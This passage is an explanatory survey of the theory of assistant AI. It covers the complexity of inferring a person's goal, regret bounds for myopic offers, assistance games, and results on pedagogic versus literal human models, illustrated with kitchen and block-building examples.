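2. Each variable becomes a decision, and the two players make the decisions in the order of the formula. The person makes the "for all" decisions by flipping a coin, whatever their goal is. The assistant makes the "there exists" decisions.
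3. At the end, the assistant earns 1 if the person's clause is true and 0 otherwise.

In a kitchen version of the example, x is whether the person adds garlic and y is whether the assistant adds chilli. The person wants either at least one of the two in the dish or at most one.

| Garlic | Chilli | Wants at least one | Doesn't want both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
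| Yes | No | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No | No | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

The assistant sees what the person does with the garlic, then does the opposite with the chilli. This satisfies either goal, so the assistant always earns 1 without learning what the person wanted.

Now suppose the assistant has to decide about the chilli first. Adding chilli always satisfies a person who wants at least one of the two, but it satisfies a person who doesn't want both only if the coin then keeps the garlic out, which happens half the time. The assistant's expected reward is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and leaving out the chilli gives the same result. The formula with y before x is false because no single choice of y works for both values of x.

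The same reasoning applies to any formula. If the formula is true, the assistant has a policy that makes every clause true however the coins land, so its expected reward is 1. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause false for some sequence of coin flips, so the expected reward is below 1. An algorithm that could always tell whether the assistant can achieve an expected reward of 1 could therefore determine whether any quantified formula is true.

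The difficulty in this proof comes partly from the coin flips. With 50 flips there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, and the best plan may need a different response to each. The number of states is small, about two for each variable, because the state only has to record which decision comes next and whether the person's clause is already true. Seeing whether the clause is true doesn't help the assistant, because a true clause stays true, and if it isn't true yet, the assistant should work on the remaining clauses anyway. Uncertainty about the goal is also essential, because an assistant that knew the clause would only have to make one of its conditions true, rather than make all the clauses true at once.

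A fixed goal does make planning easier when there is no limit on the number of steps. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent placed in one of several known MDPs without being told which. Its objective depends on what keeps happening forever, such as the kitchen always becoming clean again. The paper proves that deciding whether the agent can get its probability of success as close to 1 as desired in every MDP is PSPACE-complete, and that the problem is in P if the number of MDPs is fixed. For general POMDPs, the same question is undecidable.

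*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) connects this to how uncertainty changes over time, showing that problems with a fixed hidden environment are equivalent, up to an exponential increase in size, to POMDPs in which the agent's uncertainty never increases. An assistant that has learned which dish the person wants stays certain of it, whereas one that has just checked the oven's temperature will be unsure of it again in ten minutes. The advantage depends on the person not changing their mind.

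### How much the assistant can lose

In the PSPACE proof, the best assistant for a false formula earns less than 1, but the difference can be tiny. With m clauses and k coin flips, a policy might fail on one clause after one sequence of flips, which costs it only

$$\frac{1}{m\cdot 2^{k}}$$

in expected reward. For 100 clauses and 50 coin flips, that is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. No person would notice such a loss, and the proof by itself leaves open the possibility that nearly optimal help is easy to compute.

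Even approximating the assistant's best expected reward is hard in the worst case, which follows from an older theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues. Their paper, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, considers a player who sets some of the variables in a formula while coin flips set the others. It proves that for some constant c below 1, estimating the best expected number of true clauses to within a factor of c is PSPACE-hard. In the construction by Fern and colleagues, the assistant's expected reward is that number divided by m, the number of clauses, so estimating the reward that closely is also PSPACE-hard.

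An assistant needs a good policy, not an estimate of that policy's reward, and one can be harder to compute than the other. *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) points out that for some problems the value of the best policy is hard to compute even though the policy itself is easy to follow. Here, however, a fast policy would also provide an estimate, because a computer could simulate the assistant many times against random coin flips and average the rewards. If the assistant's help were always close enough to optimal, this would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

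In this construction, an assistant that decides everything by flipping a coin still loses at most an eighth of the reward if each clause has conditions on three different ingredients. It makes any given clause true with probability 7/8, and the best assistant can earn at most 1.

### When actions reveal the goal

Fern and colleagues call the instances in their proof "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. In those instances, the person's actions reveal practically nothing about their goal until it is too late to use the information. Someone who wants garlic or chilli would normally add it, but the person in the proof decides by coin flip. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) attributes the hardness to the lack of any constraint on the person, who can act at random or even against the assistant.

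It is natural to hope that planning becomes easy once people with different goals behave differently. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, studied how far this is true for a closely related problem, in which an agent is in one of L known MDPs that share a reward function. They assumed that whatever the agent does, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at least δ between any two of the MDPs. A short history then usually identifies the right one. Their algorithm plans in full for the first W steps, picks the MDP that best fits what happened, and from then on follows the best policy for that MDP. To come within ε of the best possible reward, it needs roughly

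$$W=\frac{2\ln(L/\varepsilon)}{\delta^{2}}$$

steps of full planning, and its running time grows like the number of states times the number of actions, raised to the power W.

This is a large improvement for long tasks, since W doesn't depend on the task's length. But with ten MDPs, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, W is about 55. In a small kitchen with 100 states and five actions, (100 × 5)⁵⁵ is about 10¹⁴⁸, so the algorithm is unusable. If the first three steps always reveal the right MDP, three steps of full planning are enough, and 500³ is only 125 million. This kind of guarantee therefore helps only when people's behaviour reveals their goals very clearly and early.

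Chen and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm for this problem runs in time polynomial in all the quantities involved, including 1/ε and 1/δ. They proved a stronger lower bound, which nearly matches their algorithm's running time, by assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

### Offers the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues got a much better guarantee by restricting what the assistant can do. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant makes an offer before each of the person's actions, and each offer helps with one particular action. It might hold out the eggs, open a door for someone walking through a building, or suggest a folder to someone saving a file.

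The model assumes that the person can pursue their goal competently without help, recognizes a useful offer, and always accepts it if it helps with an action they consider acceptable for their goal. A useless offer does no harm, because the person carries on with something else. The assistant earns 1 for every accepted offer and nothing for a rejected one. If it knew the goal, the person would accept all its offers, so its regret is the number of rejections.

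Maximizing the expected number of accepted offers is still PSPACE-complete. The proof is almost the same as before, but the coin flips come from the world instead of the person. The person accepts every offer before the last and rejects the last if their clause is false. An assistant that plans badly in these instances therefore loses at most one offer, which suggests that a simple rule might do well even though the optimal policy is intractable.

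Fern and colleagues analysed such a rule. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that would lead the person to accept it, then makes the offer with the largest total. The rule is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next offer.

Every rejection under this rule removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant offers eggs and the person takes flour instead. The assistant can cross off every goal for which eggs were acceptable, because a person with such a goal would have taken them. It can also cross off every goal for which flour was unacceptable. There are two cases:

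- If the goals that accept eggs had at least half of the remaining probability, crossing them off leaves at most half.
- If they had less than half, the goals that accept flour also had less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have offered flour. Only goals that accept flour remain.

After n rejections, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The person's real goal g is always among them, so its own prior probability P(g) can't be more than 2⁻ⁿ, and the number of rejections is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

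$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\sum_{g}P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}$$

The sum on the right is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

With 1,024 equally likely goals, the entropy is 10 bits, and the person rejects at most ten of the assistant's offers, whether the task takes 20 steps or 20,000. If one goal has a probability of ½ and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 6 bits, and the expected number of rejections is at most six.

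In general, no other policy can do much better than the myopic rule. Suppose the 1,024 goals are the ends of a path that forks ten times, and the person is equally likely to go either way at each fork. Any assistant guesses wrong half the time, so it gets five rejections on average. The general lower bound for |G| goals is log₂|G|/2, half of the myopic rule's upper bound. Fern and colleagues left open which bound is closer to the truth. Fern and Tadepalli consider the upper bound satisfying because a person who told the assistant their goal as efficiently as possible would have to communicate the same amount of information.

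The bound on rejections grows much more slowly than the computation needed to choose offers. For a person described by 100 yes-or-no traits, the rule guarantees at most 100 rejections if all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are equally likely. But to choose an offer, the assistant has to solve the same counting problem that makes exact posteriors intractable.

### Wrong priors and easier cases

If the assistant uses a prior Q instead of the true distribution P, the same argument limits the number of rejections to log₂(1/Q(g)). A person whose goal has a prior probability of one in a million would therefore reject at most 19 offers. The bound on expected regret becomes the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how badly Q approximates P. In the example where one of the 1,024 goals has a probability of ½, treating all the goals as equally likely raises this bound from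 6 rejections to 10.

If the prior assigns zero probability to the person's real goal, the bound is infinite. The guarantee also depends on the person never making a mistake. If someone who wants an omelette is distracted and ignores the eggs, the rule permanently eliminates omelettes as a possible goal.

The assistant can do better than an approximate rule in some restricted cases. In a deterministic world, each action has a predictable effect.

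| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | Assistant minimizes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | Expected regret | The myopic rule is optimal |
| One | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | In P |
| Up to a constant k | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Up to a constant k | Deterministic | Expected regret | NP-hard |
| Any number | Random | Expected regret | PSPACE-complete |

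When only one action is acceptable for each goal, the person does the same thing whatever the assistant offers. Every offer then gives the assistant the same information, so it can simply make the one most likely to be accepted. If someone would be equally happy to start with the onions or the garlic, an offer can influence which they choose and therefore what the assistant sees next, which makes planning ahead both useful and hard.

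The polynomial-time method builds a tree of the paths that lead to the different goals and computes the tree's rank. Every endpoint has rank 0. Any other point has the highest rank among its branches, plus one if at least two branches tie for the highest. The rank at the root equals the smallest possible worst-case regret. The path with ten forks has rank 10. If 1,024 recipes instead share one long routine and each branch off at a different step, the rank is 1. The assistant keeps offering the next step of the routine, and the first rejection reveals the recipe.

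The regret bound also explains why the worst-case problem with k acceptable actions is in NP. For a given goal, a plan has to branch only when the person rejects an offer, which happens at most log₂|G| times. The plan is therefore short enough to write down and check. With two acceptable actions and 1,024 goals, it has at most about a million endpoints.

### Tests with users

Real tasks often violate the assumptions behind these theorems, so Fern and colleagues tested assistants that used a more flexible method. After each action by the person, the assistant updates its posterior over the goals by Bayes' rule. It then scores each of its own actions by

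$$H(s,a)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid D)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

where Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then helping optimally with goal g. This shortcut, called QMDP, replaces the POMDP with one MDP for each goal. A faster version estimates each Q-value by simulating the person finishing the task alone after the assistant's action.

QMDP assumes that the goal will become known after one step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. In the earlier kitchen example, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 for the three dishes, suppose that waiting carries no penalty. QMDP values waiting at 0.64 × 5 + 0.32 × 8 + 0.04 × 6 = 6, because it assumes that the assistant will then know the dish. Asking has a value of 5, so the assistant waits. Waiting is sensible if the person goes on cooking and reveals the dish, but if the person is also waiting, neither ever starts. *Corrigible Assistance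 in One Round* extends QMDP to assistance games and shows that it is exact if the person and the robot can independently work out the same unambiguous link between goals and actions, because a single action by the person then reveals the goal.

Twelve computer science graduate students used the assistants in two simple games. In the first, the player walked through a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. In the second, the player cooked one of eight recipes from six ingredients on two shelves, and the assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake.

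| Game | Assistant's method | Actions needed without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Simulated finish | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | Exact Q-values | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Cooking | Simulated finish | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Cooking | Exact Q-values | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The numbers without help are calculated for a player who makes no mistakes. Real players would probably have needed more actions, so the savings may be underestimates. In the door game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not have saved 100% because the player always opened the first door. In the cooking game, the assistant using exact Q-values tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, while the one using simulated finishes helped sooner.

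The regret bound doesn't apply to the cooking game, because the players could not ignore the assistant's actions. Fern and colleagues also barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. The assistant therefore never had to plan around the most obvious trap.

Planning further ahead helped little. In tests with simulated players, searching three steps ahead in the door game raised the average saving from 54% to 62%, but increased computing time from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds per action. In the cooking game, a similar search took 1 second instead of 0.013 and raised the saving by less than one percentage point. These tests were the best case for looking ahead, because the search predicted the simulated players using the same policies they followed, which were learned from the real players.

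The third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file in a system with 226 folders, and a simulated user responded to the folder suggestions. Windows' default choice of folder required an average of 2.6 clicks, and an existing prediction program reduced this to 1.37. Fern and colleagues' assistant considered every folder and revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them, which reduced the average to 1.23 clicks.

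In all three tests, unlike in the PSPACE proof, there were few possible goals and people's actions quickly narrowed them down. The tests are good evidence that myopic help works for tasks of this kind, but little evidence about whether it works when goals are hard to list or people's actions rarely reveal them. Fern and Tadepalli also assume in their model that people ignore the assistant's reasoning, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Someone who knows that the assistant is trying to guess their goal could choose actions that make it obvious.

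## When the person and the assistant adapt to each other

In an assistance game, the person no longer follows a fixed policy. They can choose an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it, and the assistant can allow for this when it interprets the action. Each player's best plan then depends on the other's, so a solution has to specify both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by six components:

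- a set S of world states, which both players see
- a set of actions A_H for the person and another set A_R for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of value parameters, with a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the person learns its value. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. An optimal solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

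This definition doesn't directly reward the person for teaching, but the person gains whenever the assistant understands them better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

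Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an assistant that sees two staples and assumes the person ignored it concludes that θ is somewhere below ½, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. Over both stages, choosing two staples is worth 92(1 − θ) and choosing one of each is worth 51, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

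The person therefore does best by departing from expert behaviour even when the assistant expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

### Two tilers who cannot talk

An assistance game is a special case of a decentralized POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but make separate observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for even two such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. (The paper first appeared in 2000.)

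The proof starts from a tiling puzzle about a square floor with n tiles along each side. The puzzle gives several kinds of tile, a required tile for one corner, and rules about which kinds can be neighbours, and asks whether any arrangement follows all the rules. The input gives n in binary, so 30 digits are enough to describe a floor with a billion tiles along each side.

In the planning version, coin flips select two squares of the floor. Each of two tilers sees the position of one square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other sees. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their tiles break a rule. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid plan for the entire floor. The world's state stays small because it only records how the two squares are related, but a policy has to name a tile for every square.

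Bernstein and colleagues expect this planning problem to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Assistance games are an easier special case, because the person's only private information is θ, which never changes, and the assistant has none.

### One planner for both players

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to use shared information to turn a team's problem into one for a single planner. In a kitchen version of their smallest example, two cooks both know whether it is a weekday. Each also knows whether their own cupboard is full, and each has two possible actions. A cook's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of day and cupboard, so there are 16 strategies per cook and 256 pairs of strategies.

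A coordinator who knows only what day it is could give each cook a rule for what to do if the cupboard is full and if it isn't. Each cook has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs to compare for weekdays and 16 for weekends. The coordinator finds the best strategy after 32 comparisons instead of 256.

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant have the same information, except that only the person knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees the state and all past actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. One such rule is to heat the pan if the person wants an omelette, fetch the flour if they want pancakes, and boil water if they want soup.

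The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value parameter, so there are |S|·|Θ| of them. In the general decentralized problem, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

The reduction also shows that the assistant needs to remember only the current state and the posterior over θ. When the person acts, the coordinator rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different action and rescales the remaining probabilities. An optimal policy in any POMDP needs only the belief state, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this posterior.

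For a limited number of steps, this puts the game in PSPACE. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so the reduction doesn't make the game tractable in general.

It also leaves the coordinator with a huge number of actions. A rule assigns one of |A_H| actions to each θ, so the number of combinations of a rule and an assistant action is

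$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A_R|$$

With five actions for each player and ten value parameters, the coordinator has 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 options at every step. If Θ contains every combination of 100 yes-or-no traits, even writing down a single rule would take 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

### Working out the person's best action during planning

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential factor from the number of actions. A Bellman update computes the value of a plan from the values of the shorter plans that follow it. Let σ be a plan for the assistant, made up of an immediate action a_R and a follow-up plan σ(a_H) for each action the person might take. With the person's choice included in the update, the value of the plan is

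$$V_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a_H}\Big[R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,V_{\sigma(a_H)}(s',\theta)\Big]$$

The person knows θ, so the planner can work out their best response to σ separately for each θ. With ten value parameters and five actions, this takes 50 evaluations per state and plan, instead of comparing 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, rules. The answer is still optimal because, once the assistant's plan is fixed, the best action for someone who wants an omelette doesn't depend on what someone who wants soup would do. The best rule is therefore the list of best actions for each θ. The planner now only has to choose among the assistant's |A_R| actions, which in this example means five options instead of 48,828,125.

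Malik and colleagues timed both versions on a cooking game with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The change also improved approximate planners, one of which handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

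The problem is still hard because the number of branching plans grows as quickly as in other POMDPs. If the person and the assistant each have five actions, there are already about 4.7 × 10²¹ three-step plans. The planner also has to go through every member of Θ.

In some solutions, the person teaches the assistant without being programmed to. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich, made from bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the assistant infer that the person doesn't want soup. When the simulated person ignored the assistant's need to learn, the pair failed to make the right recipe up to half the time.

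### Agreeing on a code

A signal such as waiting works only if both players give it the same meaning. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colors and swapping them are both optimal conventions, but if the person follows one and the assistant the other, every request fails. The POMDP reduction avoids this problem by assuming that designers can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with people.

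To model imperfect people, Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with Q-values that allow for how each action will change the assistant's beliefs. The assistant's interpretation then depends on the Q-values, which depend on the interpretation, so the planner has to find a consistent pair, and there can be several. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, players who used one such pair made the right dish 97% of the time when β was 5, compared with 46% when the person didn't teach. When the person chose much more randomly, with β = 1, the success rates were 29% and 24%.

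The players could also learn a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-round game repeated T times. In each round, the person learns a new θ and acts. The assistant sees that action, responds, and then sees the reward. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could choose after seeing the full sequence of θs.

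Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that let the two players eventually earn an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with a reasonable amount of practice unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm can answer without ever giving a wrong yes, and most theorists expect it to be smaller than NP.

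The proof starts from the problem of covering as many items as possible with k sets. Suppose the person can signal only by putting one of k coloured bowls on the counter. The assistant can make hundreds of dishes, each satisfying some of the person's possible tastes. A policy for the assistant assigns one dish to each colour. The person then picks a colour whose dish satisfies their current taste, if there is one. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means choosing k dishes that together satisfy as many tastes as possible.

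Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some set of k dishes satisfies every taste or no set of k dishes satisfies noticeably more than 63% of the tastes. An assistance algorithm that reliably did better than 63% would distinguish the two cases. The difficulty arises only because there are fewer colours than dishes or tastes. With a colour for every dish, the person could request the right one. The assistant has no trouble with inference, and both players want the same thing.

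A simple greedy rule shows where the number 63% comes from. Suppose some k dishes satisfy every taste. Whatever the assistant has already chosen, at least one of those k dishes satisfies at least 1/k of the remaining tastes. If the assistant always adds the dish that satisfies the most remaining tastes, the fraction left after k choices is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{k}<\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

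The general algorithm also relies on diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues represent the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each made up of an action by the person and the assistant's response. The person always uses the best pair for their current θ, so an extra pair adds less when the set already contains good alternatives. Functions with this property are called submodular. If the person and the assistant each have five actions and θ has ten possible values, there are about 3 × 10¹⁰ joint policies but only 25 possible pairs. The algorithm first allows fractional choices of pairs, which makes the problem solvable by standard methods, then rounds the result to an actual policy.

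To coordinate, the person runs this algorithm and changes plans only occasionally, while the assistant learns by trial and error which response to each action earns the most. The guarantee improves slowly. With five actions each, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall from the 63% target after T rounds is at most 25/T^¼, which drops below 0.1 after about four billion rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, that number falls to about 250,000. Learning might be faster in practice than these bounds guarantee, but the person would still have to run a demanding algorithm.

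The result also assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what the players do. With three possible preferences and two signals, preferences that adapt to the players' past behaviour can make any learning method fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one reward every six rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction with a single θ, as in the original assistance game.

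### Goals that one action can reveal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of longer games that a planner can solve exactly and quickly. Its main example also shows how an assistant that takes the person's actions at face value can leave the person unable to correct it.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. For the wide shape, both remaining blocks go on the side, and for the tall shape, one goes on the side and the other on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

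Suppose the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b. If the person wants the wide shape, they have to place their block on the side. If they want the tall shape, either position is fine, so a robot that doesn't expect teaching assumes they choose the side half the time. After seeing a block on the side, its posterior for the wide shape is

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This exceeds ½ only if b is above ⅓. With b = 0.2, the posterior is ⅓, so the robot completes the tall shape by placing the last block on top. If the person instead places their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by placing its block on the side. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it whatever they do, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

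The solution is a robot that expects the person to anticipate this literal robot's behavior, including its occasional mistakes. With β = 1, the literal robot places the last block on the side 34% of the time after seeing a block on the side, and on top 12% of the time after seeing one on top. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1, so the person's expected rewards are as follows.

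| Person wants | Places block on the side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who is teaching the robot and wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top. If the person starts with a block on the side instead, the robot can infer that they want the wide shape. A robot that reasons this way completes the right shape whatever its prior was.

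*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a game action-separable if the best actions for a teaching person with one goal are not best for any other goal, and if signalling the goal leaves the pair no worse off than if the robot had known it all along. One round of this reasoning then gives an optimal solution to the full game, because no pair can do better than one in which the robot knows the goal from the start, and these players do equally well.

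Once an algorithm has the optimal values for each known goal, it can check both conditions and find the solution in time proportional to |Θ|·|A_H|·|A_R|. With ten goals and five actions each for the person and the assistant, that is 250 combinations. But a game of that size can't be action-separable, because each goal needs at least one action of its own and there are only five. The office supplies game isn't action-separable either, because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up some reward to send the signal.

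The method also depends on the person noticing small differences. If the literal robot has β = 10, it almost never makes a mistake, and someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.0025 by starting with the top. A perfectly rational person would still start there every time, but a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would do so only 50.06% of the time, so the robot would learn almost nothing from that choice.

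### When people do not teach as expected

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two mistakes an assistant can make. The assistant can assume a person is teaching when they are simply acting, or it can take a teacher's actions literally. We can work out how often each combination of person and assistant builds the right shape in the block example, with b = 0.2 and robots and teachers that don't make random mistakes.

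| Person | Robot | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | 100% |
| Teaches | Takes actions literally | 80% |
| Just acts | Takes actions literally | 80% |
| Just acts | Expects teaching | 60% |

The last combination does worst because someone who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching places their block on the side half the time. When they do, the robot becomes certain that they want the wide shape.

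Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations always come in this order, though some may tie, in any game with a shared reward. The proof has three steps. The robot that expects teaching is the best response to a teacher, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who just acts, because a teacher is defined as improving on that behaviour. The literal robot is the best response to someone who just acts, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person.

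They also tested both assumptions on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's score would add to their own payment. Even with these participants, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours at least as often as the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the robot that expected teaching had done better.

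People's behaviour explains part of this. The teaching model described only 70% of the participants in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the full result, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour much better did not improve its guesses about the colours.

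Milli and Dragan give a small example in which better predictions of behaviour lead to worse inferences about goals. One model matches the observed behaviour for each goal exactly, yet a less accurate model assigns a higher probability to the true goals. This is because the prior treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, the accurate model would do just as well. Real priors over human values are unlikely to be exactly right, so the problem could easily occur in practice.

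In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's expectations. The pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the person taught, about 70% when the person acted rationally without teaching, and about 40% when the person also made random mistakes. In a pilot study, ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it was clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five possible recipes. The participants knew which robot expected teaching, but many reported behaving the same way with both.

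*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to the person, even when its model of them is wrong. The block example supports this. Among people who just act, switching from the literal robot to one that expects teaching raises the success rate from 0% to 100% for those who want the wide shape and lowers it from 100% to 50% for those who want the tall one. But people who want the tall shape can fix the problem by placing their block on top next time, whereas people who want the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot, whatever they learn to do.

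## What approximation keeps and what it loses

Anyone who builds an assistant has to replace the exact posterior and the exact plan with something a computer can find. The result may not be close to the ideal agent, because even approximating the ideal can be intractable. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made a similar point about cognitive science in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Supporters of Bayesian models of the mind had accepted that exact inference is intractable, but argued that the mind only approximates it. Kwisthout and his colleagues answered that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability". Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, where it is NP-hard even to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum.

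In their letter, Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate programs often run fast and do well. They argue that the programs succeed on inputs for which the problem is easy, while the models are meant to cover all inputs. They propose restricting the models to inputs for which the problem is provably tractable, such as networks of small treewidth.

### Three meanings of "approximately right"

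Kwisthout and van Rooij later distinguished three meanings of "approximate answer". Suppose an assistant is inferring whether someone likes each of garlic, chilli and cream, and the exact posterior has these entries, with the remaining probability spread over the other five combinations.

| Garlic | Chilli | Cream | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.30 |
| No | No | No | 0.29 |
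| Yes | Yes | No | 0.02 |

The right answer, in the first row, is that the person likes all three ingredients. A value-approximation is an answer nearly as probable as the right one. The second row qualifies, even though it is wrong about every ingredient. A structure-approximation is an answer that resembles the right one. The third row qualifies because it is right about two of the three ingredients, but it is very improbable. An expectation-approximation is an answer from a procedure that usually returns the right answer and occasionally returns something else.

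The theorems the letter cites are about value-approximation. The letter's general conclusion is broader, but other results support it. Finding an answer guaranteed to resemble the most probable one is also NP-hard, and Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that a procedure that is usually right can need exponentially many samples.

One approximation uses voting. The assistant draws a person's mood at random, finds the value system that best explains the person's behaviour in that mood, repeats this, and returns the most frequent winner. With two candidates, if one wins in 90% of moods, five draws give the right majority 99% of the time. If it wins in only 51% of moods, the assistant needs nearly 7,000 draws to be right 95% of the time, and the margin can be far smaller, which requires even more draws. The method is therefore tractable only if a clear majority of moods give the same winner, and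 if the network has small treewidth and few possible values per variable, so that each draw is easy to evaluate.

It is also unclear when one computation counts as an approximation of another rather than a different computation. *Approximating Bayes?* (Levy, 2025) examines three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with each. Levy's earlier paper, *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), argues that models which rely on approximations can't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards, and criticizes the reply that people are "approximately" rational.

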